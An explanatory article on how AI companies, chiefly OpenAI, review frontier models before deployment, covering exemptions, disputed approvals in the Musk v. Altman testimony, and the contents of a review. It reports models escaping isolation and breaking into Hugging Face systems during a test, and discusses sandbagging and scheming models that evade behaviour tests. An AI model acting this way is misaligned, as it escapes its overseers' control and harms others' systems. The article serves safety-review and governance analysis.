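# Internal safety review of frontier AI models: approval, exemptions and records

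## What is an internal safety review, and what counts as an exemption?

In an internal safety review, a company examines whether one of its AI models is safe enough to put to use. Specialists test the model for dangerous abilities, a group of colleagues weighs the results against the planned safeguards, and someone with authority decides whether to release it. The public mostly learns about this work from the model's system card, which describes the safety tests and their results and is usually published at release.

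Many releases do not get a full review, often for good reason. Companies update their models frequently, and repeating every test after every small change would take up experts' time and reveal little. An exemption is a decision that a release may proceed without a full review. Exemptions cause trouble when people later disagree about whether anyone granted one. According to sworn testimony in 2026, two OpenAI executives gave different accounts of whether a model was exempt.

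### Frontier models and the stages of release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Laws and company policies draw the line in different places, and OpenAI alone has two policies, so a claim that a model "fell outside the policy" is unclear unless it names the policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties and covers the models that California and EU law single out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own rules for severe risks and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* has a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds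 of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, a partner company, the participants in a limited test or the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that statement, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

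The stages differ in what the model can access and who uses it. During research, the model runs in an isolated computing environment, often before its safety training is finished, and OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. During internal deployment, the model is no longer isolated. Employees use it for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. External deployment adds far more users, some of them hostile, and OpenAI brings in outside testers beforehand for its most capable models. A trial with a single partner doesn't clearly belong to either deployment stage, because the model has left the company but OpenAI describes external deployment as providing the model widely to individuals and organisations. A review policy therefore needs to state which rules apply to such trials.

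A company that reviews models only before public release will miss the ones it never means to release. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞 reported that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) added that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. By September, OpenAI was arguing for a checkpoint during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is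 training by trial and graded feedback.

Reviews can also happen after people have started using a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that some employees could use on a limited basis. It failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, added monitoring and then restored limited access. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' published policies, lists evaluation during training, before deployment and after deployment among the features those policies share.

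### Who produces the evidence, who advises and who decides

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) divided safety review among four parties. A Preparedness team would run the evaluations, collect information on misuse and send a monthly report upwards. The Safety Advisory Group would judge the strength of the evidence and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designated, would be the approver. The board of directors would oversee the approver and could reverse a decision.

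Only the approver's decision lets a release go ahead, but people in other roles can easily talk as if they had approved it too. A tester may call a model "cleared" because its scores stayed below a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. A member of the review body may use the same word to mean that the group recommended release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, describes the advisory group's possible recommendations as ranging from "approving deployment" to requesting stronger protections, even though the next sentence gives the final decision to the company's leadership. The leadership may also decide without the group, so a missing recommendation is weak evidence that nobody approved a release.

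The team that produces the evidence has no vote, but the others depend on it because a review body can consider only the tests that somebody has run. This is why a staffing dispute at OpenAI drew attention in August 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

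### From ad hoc boards to legal duties

In 2022, ad hoc boards did most safety reviews. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body, reviewed releases in the GPT-4 period and later became the subject of the disputed testimony. OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023 and issued its first Preparedness Framework that December. By then, other organisations had begun publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, a format proposed by the independent evaluator METR. Companies made further voluntary commitments at the international AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul, and OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress before the Paris summit in February 2025. EU and Californian rules added legal duties in 2025 and 2026, and in May 2026 OpenAI published its governance framework to explain how its practices fit them. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was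 rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building, so the April 2025 version is best read as a statement of the rules at that date.

### Why approval belongs to a version and a use

An internal safety review examines one version of a model, offered to certain users with certain tools and safeguards. Approval status records whether that version has been approved, refused, exempted or not yet considered for that use.

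Whether a safety argument holds can depend on who has access to the model and what the system allows it to do. OpenAI lists several claims a company might use to show that a dangerous ability will not lead to severe harm. One is that the people with access can be trusted. That may be true of a group of vetted biologists, but it no longer holds when the company opens the same model to everyone. Another is that the model cannot cause the harm because the system gives it no means of acting. This may be true of a chat window but false of a coding agent with a customer's files and network credentials, even though both products could use identical weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

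The required safeguards can also depend on the use. For a model that reaches the "High" level of cyberattack ability, the 2025 framework requires strong safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and strong safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully for large-scale internal deployment. If a company has good evidence about how the model behaves among its staff but no adequate defence against criminals who sign up as customers, it could properly approve the model for employees and refuse it for the public.

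Versions matter because developers keep training a model after naming it. In 2023 OpenAI planned to repeat its evaluations whenever effective computing power more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The 2025 text also covers smaller updates if their abilities rise unexpectedly, and significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).

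An approval can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting techniques may later reveal more capability in the same weights. So its governance framework requires the company to record why it finds the remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold".

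### Four meanings of "it did not need review"

If a product manager says a model was released without a full review because "it did not need one," the answer could refer to any of three kinds of exemption. It could also cover an omission, in which the company released the model without review and nobody decided that review could be skipped.

| What happened | Does the review policy apply? | Did someone decide before release? | What has to be true for the decision to be sound |
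|---|---|---|---|
| Scope decision | No, according to the ruling | Yes | The model or change really lies outside the policy |
| Reliance on an earlier review | Yes | Yes | The earlier review covers this version and this use |
| Waiver | Yes | Yes | Someone with the power to excuse the step had good reason to do so |
| Omission | Nobody settled the question | No | There is no decision to assess |

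A scope decision is a ruling that the policy does not apply. For example, a small model might sort customer emails by topic. The responsible person looks at what it can do, sees no plausible route to a dangerous ability and rules it out of scope. Anyone who doubts the ruling would examine the model's abilities and the policy's wording.

A company that relies on an earlier review accepts that the policy applies to a new model but holds that the earlier review already covers it. For example, it might compress an approved model to make it cheaper to run, then offer it in the same product with the same safeguards. OpenAI allows this when the original model has not crossed the High threshold. Versions that the company compresses or fine-tunes from such a model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their abilities have grown significantly. A sceptic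 would compare the two releases, because the new version may be harmless in most respects but differ in the one that the earlier review depended on.

OpenAI's 2025 text makes these two exemptions easy to confuse because it puts both in a single test of scope. The framework covers a deployment if the model might plausibly reach a capability threshold and no earlier Safeguards Report, the company's written account of its protections, addresses the risks at that level. A release can therefore be out of scope because the model is weak, or because the model is strong but an existing report already addresses the risks. A capability estimate can support the first reason, but the second requires a comparison with the earlier report.

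With a waiver, the policy applies and no earlier review fills the gap, but someone decides that the company may skip a required step. For example, a policy might give outside testers two weeks with each new model. If the current model turns out to have a serious security flaw, an executive might release its replacement after four days of testing. That may well be the safer choice, but it leaves a requirement unmet, and the executive has accepted whatever risk the missing ten days might have revealed. The 2025 framework does not use the word "waiver". Its fast track for urgent cases speeds up the advisory group's work without removing it. The leadership's power to decide without the group is closer to a waiver.

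An omission leaves no ruling to examine. For example, an engineer might switch on an approved model in a new product for a few outside customers, and the safety staff might find out the following week. If the manager then says the release did not need review, that is an opinion formed after the event. The manager may be right, in that the review body would have exempted the release if asked, but nobody with authority looked at it while it could still be stopped. A later ruling can settle whether the product stays available, but it cannot replace a decision made before release.

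Real cases can be less clear. A colleague with no power to grant exemptions may have told the engineer to go ahead. Someone did then make a decision, and the dispute is over whether that person had the authority to make it. Or the engineer may have sincerely believed that the legal department had ruled on the matter, but that belief is not evidence that it had.

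## What happened when OpenAI's leaders gave different accounts of a model's approval?

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Part of their complaint concerned safety approvals. Altman had told them that safety reviewers had approved a set of GPT-4 features, but one director, Helen Toner, found that the reviewers had not approved all of them. Altman had also not told the directors that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India before the reviewers looked at it. He had told his chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the legal department had said another model did not need review. When she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, he gave her a different account.

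These three incidents differ, though press reports often merge them into one story about a chief executive who lied to get around safety checks. Only the exchange with Murati involves a claimed exemption. The GPT-4 features are a case of misreported approval, because Altman said they had passed review. The India test is an omission, since no evidence has emerged that anyone decided it could skip review.

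Most of the sworn evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, filed the current suit in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the company's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions (sworn pretrial interviews) of most of the main figures. Heath published excerpts in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The trial opened in a federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

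### Two boards with different jobs

Witnesses and reporters use "the board" for two different bodies. The board of directors oversaw the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 it had six members: Altman, Brockman, Toner, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. OpenAI ran the other body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), jointly with Microsoft. "The board" means the directors in a sentence such as "Altman did not tell the board" and the DSB in one such as "The model went through the board."

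Because the DSB belonged to both companies, a test run by Microsoft could breach its process even if OpenAI's own staff had released nothing. The DSB was also new and had no settled methods. Lopatto, who covered the trial live, noted Toner's view that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which leaves no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Toner said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A DSB approval in 2022 was therefore modest evidence that a model was safe. The two companies' process still called for that approval, and the disputes are about whether it was given or needed. OpenAI has since moved to a different approval structure.

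| | GPT-4 features | India test | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | December 2022 | Before the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 | 2023 |
| What Altman reportedly said | The DSB had approved three enhancements | Nothing | The legal department had said that the model did not need DSB review |
| To whom | The directors | The directors were the people he did not tell | Mira Murati |
| Medium | Unclear | None | A Slack message in one account, a conversation in another |
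| What has surfaced | McCauley's deposition; press accounts of Toner's check | McCauley's deposition; trial testimony by Rosie Campbell, a former employee | Murati's deposition; screenshots that she supplied |
| Who or what could confirm it | Toner, DSB members, the DSB's decisions on each enhancement | The Microsoft staff who ran the test, DSB members | Kwon, Altman, the original messages, the DSB's file |
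| Type | Misreported approval | Omission | Alleged exemption |

### The GPT-4 features

The most detailed published account comes from *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, whose book about OpenAI the newspaper excerpted in March 2025. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that excerpt, Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The blogger thezvi gives the same figures in *OpenAI #12* and adds that Altman made the claim explicitly. Both accounts retell Hagey's reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

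McCauley's sworn deposition is separate evidence. A lawyer asked her whether the incidents behind the dismissal included Altman's statement that the safety board had approved all three enhancements. She replied, "Yes, that was a factor." The number three came from the lawyer's question, and McCauley accepted it. Her answer is good evidence that the directors believed Altman had made the claim and held it against him. It is weaker evidence of what the DSB had decided, because she was describing the directors' reasons, not reading from the DSB's records.

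Neither *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* nor McCauley's answer names the three enhancements, so it is hard to know what "not approved" meant for the other two. The DSB might have refused them or still been considering them, or nobody might have submitted them. If the DSB was close to a decision, Altman could have reported an approval he expected as though it had already happened, which would be careless but not necessarily dishonest. A refusal would be much harder to explain that way. A dated record of any decision on each enhancement would show which of these happened.

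It is also unclear whether OpenAI released either enhancement while it lacked approval. If it did, OpenAI failed to get approval before release, in addition to giving a false report. Even if it did not, and users faced no added risk, the directors lost a chance to do their job, because a director who hears that reviewers approved three features has little reason to ask what worried them about two of those features. Toner discovered the discrepancy because she asked for the documents.

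### The India test

McCauley complained that Altman said nothing about a GPT-4 test released in India without joint safety board review. In her deposition, she agreed that his failure to disclose it was one of the directors' reasons for dismissing him. No one has described Altman as saying that the test had approval or did not need it.

The incident came up again at trial when Rosie Campbell testified that GPT-4 had gone into use in India before the DSB reviewed it, as TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell was concerned about whether OpenAI routinely followed its safety processes as much as about the particular model. She wanted "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably". If staff follow a process only when a model looks dangerous, they have to guess the result of the review before it takes place.

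In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. In its first public response, Microsoft denied this, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The denial does not fit easily with what McCauley and Campbell later said under oath, although the accusations are slightly different. Kokotajlo's complaint was about inadequate testing, while the two women described a missing DSB review. Microsoft could have tested the model carefully by its own standards and still have skipped the joint board, so a denial that covered only the quality of the testing would not address the missing review.

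Altman's responsibility is less certain than some retellings suggest. According to thezvi, Altman "allowed Microsoft to launch the test". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* claims only that he failed to tell the directors about it, and McCauley's testimony supports only this narrower claim. Even that claim depends on when he found out. If he knew about the test when he briefed the directors, he withheld something they plainly needed to know. If he learned of it later, what matters is how long he then waited to tell them. McCauley's published answer does not include the date Altman learned of the test.

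Someone at Microsoft may have thought that a limited test did not count as a release, but nobody has produced a ruling to that effect from before the test began. Small tests can also be hard to undo. The blogger thezvi identifies the India model with "Sydney", as Bing's early chatbot became known, and argues that its behaviour plausibly had lasting effects because records of it entered the training data of later models. This explanation is speculative but reasonable, and withdrawing the product would not reverse such effects.

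People often link this complaint to a different one about disclosure. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired in bombshell*. McCauley also named Altman's failure to inform them as a reason for the dismissal, but in answer to a separate question. This second complaint is about notice to the directors and does not establish whether the DSB had reviewed ChatGPT.

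### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

The exchange about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, has left the most evidence of the three incidents and is the only one that centers on an exemption. At trial on 6 May 2026, jurors watched Murati's video deposition, which Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She then asked Kwon, now the company's chief strategy officer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

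Peters's report describes the model only as one of OpenAI's GPT models. The name GPT-4 Turbo comes from other depositions, in which lawyers asked McCauley and Sutskever about it. McCauley agreed that one reason for Altman's dismissal was that he had misrepresented what the legal department had told him about that model, and added that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect".

The lawyer's question to Murati began, "As you understand it, was Mr. Altman telling the truth", and she answered, "No." Her answer clearly shows that she disbelieved him, but she had not heard the conversation between Altman and the lawyers. She concluded that Altman's statement was untrue after asking Kwon what he thought. Her testimony is therefore stronger evidence that Altman's and Kwon's accounts differed than that Altman lied. Altman might have invented the ruling, but he might also have taken a loose remark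 from Kwon as a firm answer, or stretched a narrow legal opinion into a general one.

Reports differ on whether Kwon flatly denied making the assertion. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, wrote that the lawyer denied ever making it, and thezvi wrote the same of OpenAI's "head lawyer". Both drew on Hagey. Murati's reported testimony that the accounts differed is weaker, since two accounts can differ without one being a flat denial. Kwon is best placed to settle this by saying whether he discussed the model with Altman, what he was asked and how he replied.

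During Sutskever's deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked whether he was sure that Kwon had been general counsel at the time. Sutskever did not remember Kwon's title. If Kwon had already changed jobs, "the legal department" might have meant somebody else, and Altman and Kwon could both have been telling the truth about different conversations. This is only a possibility, since no such lawyer has been named in the published testimony. A written ruling naming the lawyer would have removed the doubt as soon as Altman mentioned it.

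#### How much of the evidence comes from Murati

Several people appear to support the account of the Turbo exchange, but much of what they know came through Murati. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request, with a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He testified that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon. McCauley referred to screenshots that the directors had seen.

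Eddy then asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and he did not know. She asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," Sutskever replied, explaining that he had relied on second-hand knowledge. He said he had not learned any facts that changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

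Sutskever's memo therefore adds little to Murati's word about what Kwon said. According to Al-Sibai, Altman made his claim about the lawyer in a Slack message, and Murati took a screenshot of it that she later shared with the directors. If so, the message is direct evidence of what Altman told her, regardless of her memory or motives. Peters described Murati as checking with Kwon after speaking with Altman, which suggests a conversation, though there could easily have been both. The full thread would show Altman's exact words and whether he was reporting a decision or offering an impression.

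#### What kind of exemption Altman was describing

The ruling Altman described could have been about the DSB's remit, or it could have relied on the DSB's earlier review of GPT-4. A lawyer might reasonably interpret the remit, but whether an old review covers a new version is largely a technical question, which a legal department could not answer without help from the people who had tested both models.

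Some retellings changed the claim again. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, wrote that Altman had said the legal team cleared the model to "bypass" the DSB, which sounds like a waiver. Al-Sibai wrote that the product supposedly needed no safety review at all. Murati's account is narrower than either, because a model that skipped the DSB could still go through OpenAI's own tests.

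Retellings also disagree about how the episode ended. In 2025 thezvi treated GPT-4 Turbo as having skipped the DSB and called that decision "not crazy", while condemning a lie about the lawyer's opinion as "highly unacceptable". A year later, Murati testified to a jury that she had sent the model to the DSB. Her account carries more weight, since she was describing her own actions under oath and the DSB's file could confirm it. If she is right, OpenAI did not release the model unreviewed, and the supposed exemption never took effect because she doubted what she had heard and knew whom to ask. Someone less senior or more trusting might have accepted the chief executive's word and gone ahead without the review.

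### How Altman and OpenAI responded

Musk's lawyers cross-examined Altman about his honesty in May 2026, citing testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner, Axios reported. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to weaken a competitor of Musk's company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman told one news outlet that the directors' loss of trust would be "a better question for them".

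Musk's motives are relevant to why he sued, and perhaps to how his lawyers chose their evidence, but they have little bearing on what Altman told Murati in 2023, before the lawsuit existed. OpenAI's more useful reply was Eddy's questioning of Sutskever, which addressed the quality of the evidence. She established that he had accused Altman of lying without speaking to Kwon or others named in the memo. When she asked why he hadn't spoken to them, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He also said the process leading to Altman's removal had been rushed, which he attributed to the directors' inexperience.

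OpenAI's lawyers instead got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. xAI's founder had brought the case, and her concession undercut his claim to be the defender of AI safety. It does not conflict with her testimony about India, because a company can have better safety practices than a rival and still let a test go ahead without the required review.

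Murati criticised both Altman and the directors who dismissed him. She described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related" and gave the disagreement over the model as an example of how he had made her job harder. She faulted the directors for dismissing him and testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She has since founded a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives OpenAI's defenders a reason to question her motives. But she had supplied the screenshots by November 2023, well before she left OpenAI, and her criticism of the directors makes it unlikely that she was determined to destroy Altman.

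### The outside review of Altman's dismissal

After Altman returned, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine his dismissal. The committee's members were Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair, and the economist Larry Summers. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous directors, not from concerns about product safety or security. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

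This can be reconciled with McCauley's testimony, even though three of the reasons she confirmed involve the DSB. A director may think that GPT-4 Turbo is perfectly safe and still object to a false statement about who exempted it. On that reading, the directors were concerned about whether they could rely on what Altman told them, and safety review was one of the subjects on which they felt misled. The blogger thezvi reached a similar conclusion from Hagey's reporting, arguing that the dismissal was about ordinary executive misconduct and had little to do with fears of dangerous AI.

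The review is less helpful on the incidents themselves, because OpenAI published only a summary, which does not discuss the GPT-4 features, the India test or the Turbo exchange. The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal concerns how serious his behaviour was as a whole, so it does not rule out that he misstated an approval.

Sutskever and McCauley had different views of the committee's independence. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he felt too removed from the process to judge the investigation's integrity. McCauley had worried that Taylor might be partial to Altman, who had earlier proposed him as a director. She recalled, with some hesitation, that Taylor may have mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Her concern is a reason to want the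 full report, but it is not evidence that the law firm reached the wrong conclusion.

### What the jury decided

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk said he planned to appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

The verdict did not settle what happened in any of the three incidents. Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable mission, and the incidents were part of the evidence about Altman's dismissal and his honesty. During Sutskever's deposition, Eddy said that a magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant, but Sutskever's lawyer complained that such details had only a "very attenuated" connection to the lawsuit.

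Altman's credibility was still part of the trial. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury, she said the outcome would depend partly on whether jurors believed the witnesses, according to Heath. But a verdict for OpenAI does not show which witnesses the jurors believed, or on which points. A juror could have accepted all of Murati's testimony about Kwon and still found that Musk had not proved his case.

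## What should a pre-deployment safety review contain?

The DSB had no settled method to follow when it reviewed GPT-4. Developers have since written down what a review should cover, in a fairly standard order. Reviewers describe the release exactly, work out how it could cause severe harm, test whether the model has the abilities that harm would require, test the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI divides the evidence between a Capabilities Report, which describes what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report, which describes what would stop someone, or the model itself, from using those abilities to cause severe harm.

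### The release and the ways it could cause harm

The description of the release should cover the model version, the tools the model can use, its safeguards and who will have access, because an approval holds only for that combination. The file should also show which version the testers had. Otherwise, if the company trains the model further after testing, reviewers can't judge whether the results still apply.

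Reviewers then need threat models, which describe who might cause severe harm, how the AI would help them and which steps would lead to the harm. OpenAI tracks an area of ability closely only if it meets five criteria. Testers must be able to measure the ability, there must be a plausible route from it to harm, and the harm must be severe. People must also have been unable to cause the harm with the tools of 2021, and it must either strike at once or have no feasible remedy. In 2025 three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means using AI to speed up AI research.

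The choice of threat models matters because testers build their tests around them. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying it did not fit the criteria, and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. A year later, OpenAI's governance framework included loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation, such as election interference. Reviewers who worked only from the 2025 document would have no threat model for election interference.

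Some risks are hard to test before release. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing beforehand. That is reasonable, since such a campaign depends on how many people use the model and what they do with its output. The review should still list the risks left to monitoring, so that an approver does not mistake a missing test for a good result.

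### Drawing out the model's full ability

A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests will score badly on a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not it has them. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. OpenAI aims to match what a capable attacker could extract, so its testers use the most powerful settings, a variant of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model plan, use tools and try again). If the company intends to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because outsiders will be able to.

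OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model that the framework covers. Each test has an indicative threshold, a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. The tests measure danger indirectly, so OpenAI sometimes checks them with slower "deep dives". These can include laboratory studies, expert consultations and red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

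The Capabilities Report contains the automated results and anything that should affect how people interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group may use the report to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or it may ask for a deep dive.

#### Why one round of testing gives a lower bound

One round of testing shows only the least that a model can do, because a model that fails a task might later succeed with a better prompt or better tools. Before approving a model for release without extra safeguards, reviewers need to know the most it could do in the hands of a skilled attacker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post on the 2025 revision, proposes that reviewers add a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of the gain from better elicitation, to the measured score. Suppose the indicative threshold is 60 tasks out of 100 and the model completes 48.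 If improved scaffolds added 15 tasks to the scores of earlier models, reviewers should treat this one as if it had scored 63, which is above the threshold.

The post criticised OpenAI for having no such buffer. The company's governance framework of May 2026 partly addresses that criticism. OpenAI now refers to "appropriate safety margins" and reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. But it doesn't state the size of the margins, so outsiders can't tell how cautious they are.

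A model might also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability.

#### Comparing the results with a threshold

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and the company must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, and the company must have safeguards while developing it.

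The wording of a threshold can leave much to judgement. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives "meaningful" help to novices trying to create a known threat. The critical post points out that this could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. Two careful reviewers could read the same laboratory study and disagree about whether the model had reached High. A Capabilities Report should therefore explain how the threshold was interpreted as well as whether the model reached it.

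### Testing how the model behaves

Capability tests measure what a model could do if someone directed it towards harm. Reviewers also need to know how it behaves when it is left to work on an ordinary task. This has become more important as companies sell agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

OpenAI lists several kinds of evidence that a model will not cause severe harm without being instructed to. Testers can create situations designed to elicit deception or actions that exceed the model's instructions. They can also review records of how earlier models behaved in use, or run the new model at scale in realistic settings and check whether it stays within what users asked for.

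*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that behaviour tests are weak evidence of safety if a model is scheming, that is, pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model could misbehave so rarely that testers would probably never see it. Records of earlier models are even weaker evidence, because the new model may scheme even if they didn't. Behaviour tests can still find more common kinds of failure, but a clean result should count for less as a model becomes better at recognising a test.

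### Testing the safeguards

For each route to severe harm, OpenAI identifies a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a level of performance that it has to reach. The company then compiles a Safeguards Report, which should include four things:

- the ways in which the release could lead to severe harm, each matched to the safeguards and security controls that address it
- details of how well those safeguards work
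- an assessment of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once they are in place
- any notable limitations of the information

The right measurement depends on the safeguard. If the company relies on the model's refusals, expert attackers can try to get past them, and testers can record how much effort it took to succeed. If it relies on monitoring, testers can measure how much misuse the monitors detect and how quickly staff respond. If it relies on identity checks, testers can check whether a banned customer can open a new account.

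Before 2025, OpenAI had planned to repeat its capability tests on a model with safeguards switched on. It dropped this method as flawed. Safeguards usually block direct requests, so the protected model scores low even if a determined user could bypass them within hours.

The list of limitations is the item a busy team is most likely to neglect, but it may be the most useful to the approver. A report might show that attackers failed to break a safeguard. If it also states that they had two days and worked only in English, the approver can judge how much to rely on the result.

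The critical post's main complaint about this part of the framework is the standard of proof. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI does not define what is sufficient. A pass mark for each safeguard would help if the company sets it before seeing the results and includes it in the report. Otherwise, people who want to release the model can decide afterwards that the results were good enough.

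### Securing the model and the tests

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the monitoring, account bans and identity checks that the company applies on its own servers, so the review should assess security separately. OpenAI requires strong security controls for a model at the High level in any of its three areas. These controls include strict limits on access, records of who used that access, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. For AI self-improvement, they are the only safeguard required at the High level.

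Outsiders can't easily judge a company's security from stated principles. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asks for checkable statements, such as that a competent team tried a particular attack and failed. Internal reviewers could require the same kind of statement.

Testing can itself be dangerous, because testers have to remove some of a model's safeguards to measure its full ability at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models behind the Hugging Face breach were running with reduced safeguards for this reason. A review should therefore assess the test environment before testing starts, and assume the model has already reached the capability level that the tests are meant to detect.

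According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the company's models went rogue. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The release date put pressure on the safety of the testing as well as its thoroughness.

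### Testing by outsiders

Outside testers bring skills that a company may lack, and they have less to lose if a release is delayed. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI uses them to evaluate a model or attack its safeguards if it decides that a release warrants it and if suitable testers are available. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes this policy as weaker but more honest than the first version's promise of independent audits of test results. The post says OpenAI ignored that promise.

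Governments can also ask for time to test a model before its public release. In 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that there was time to assess its capabilities. It launched the model publicly on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

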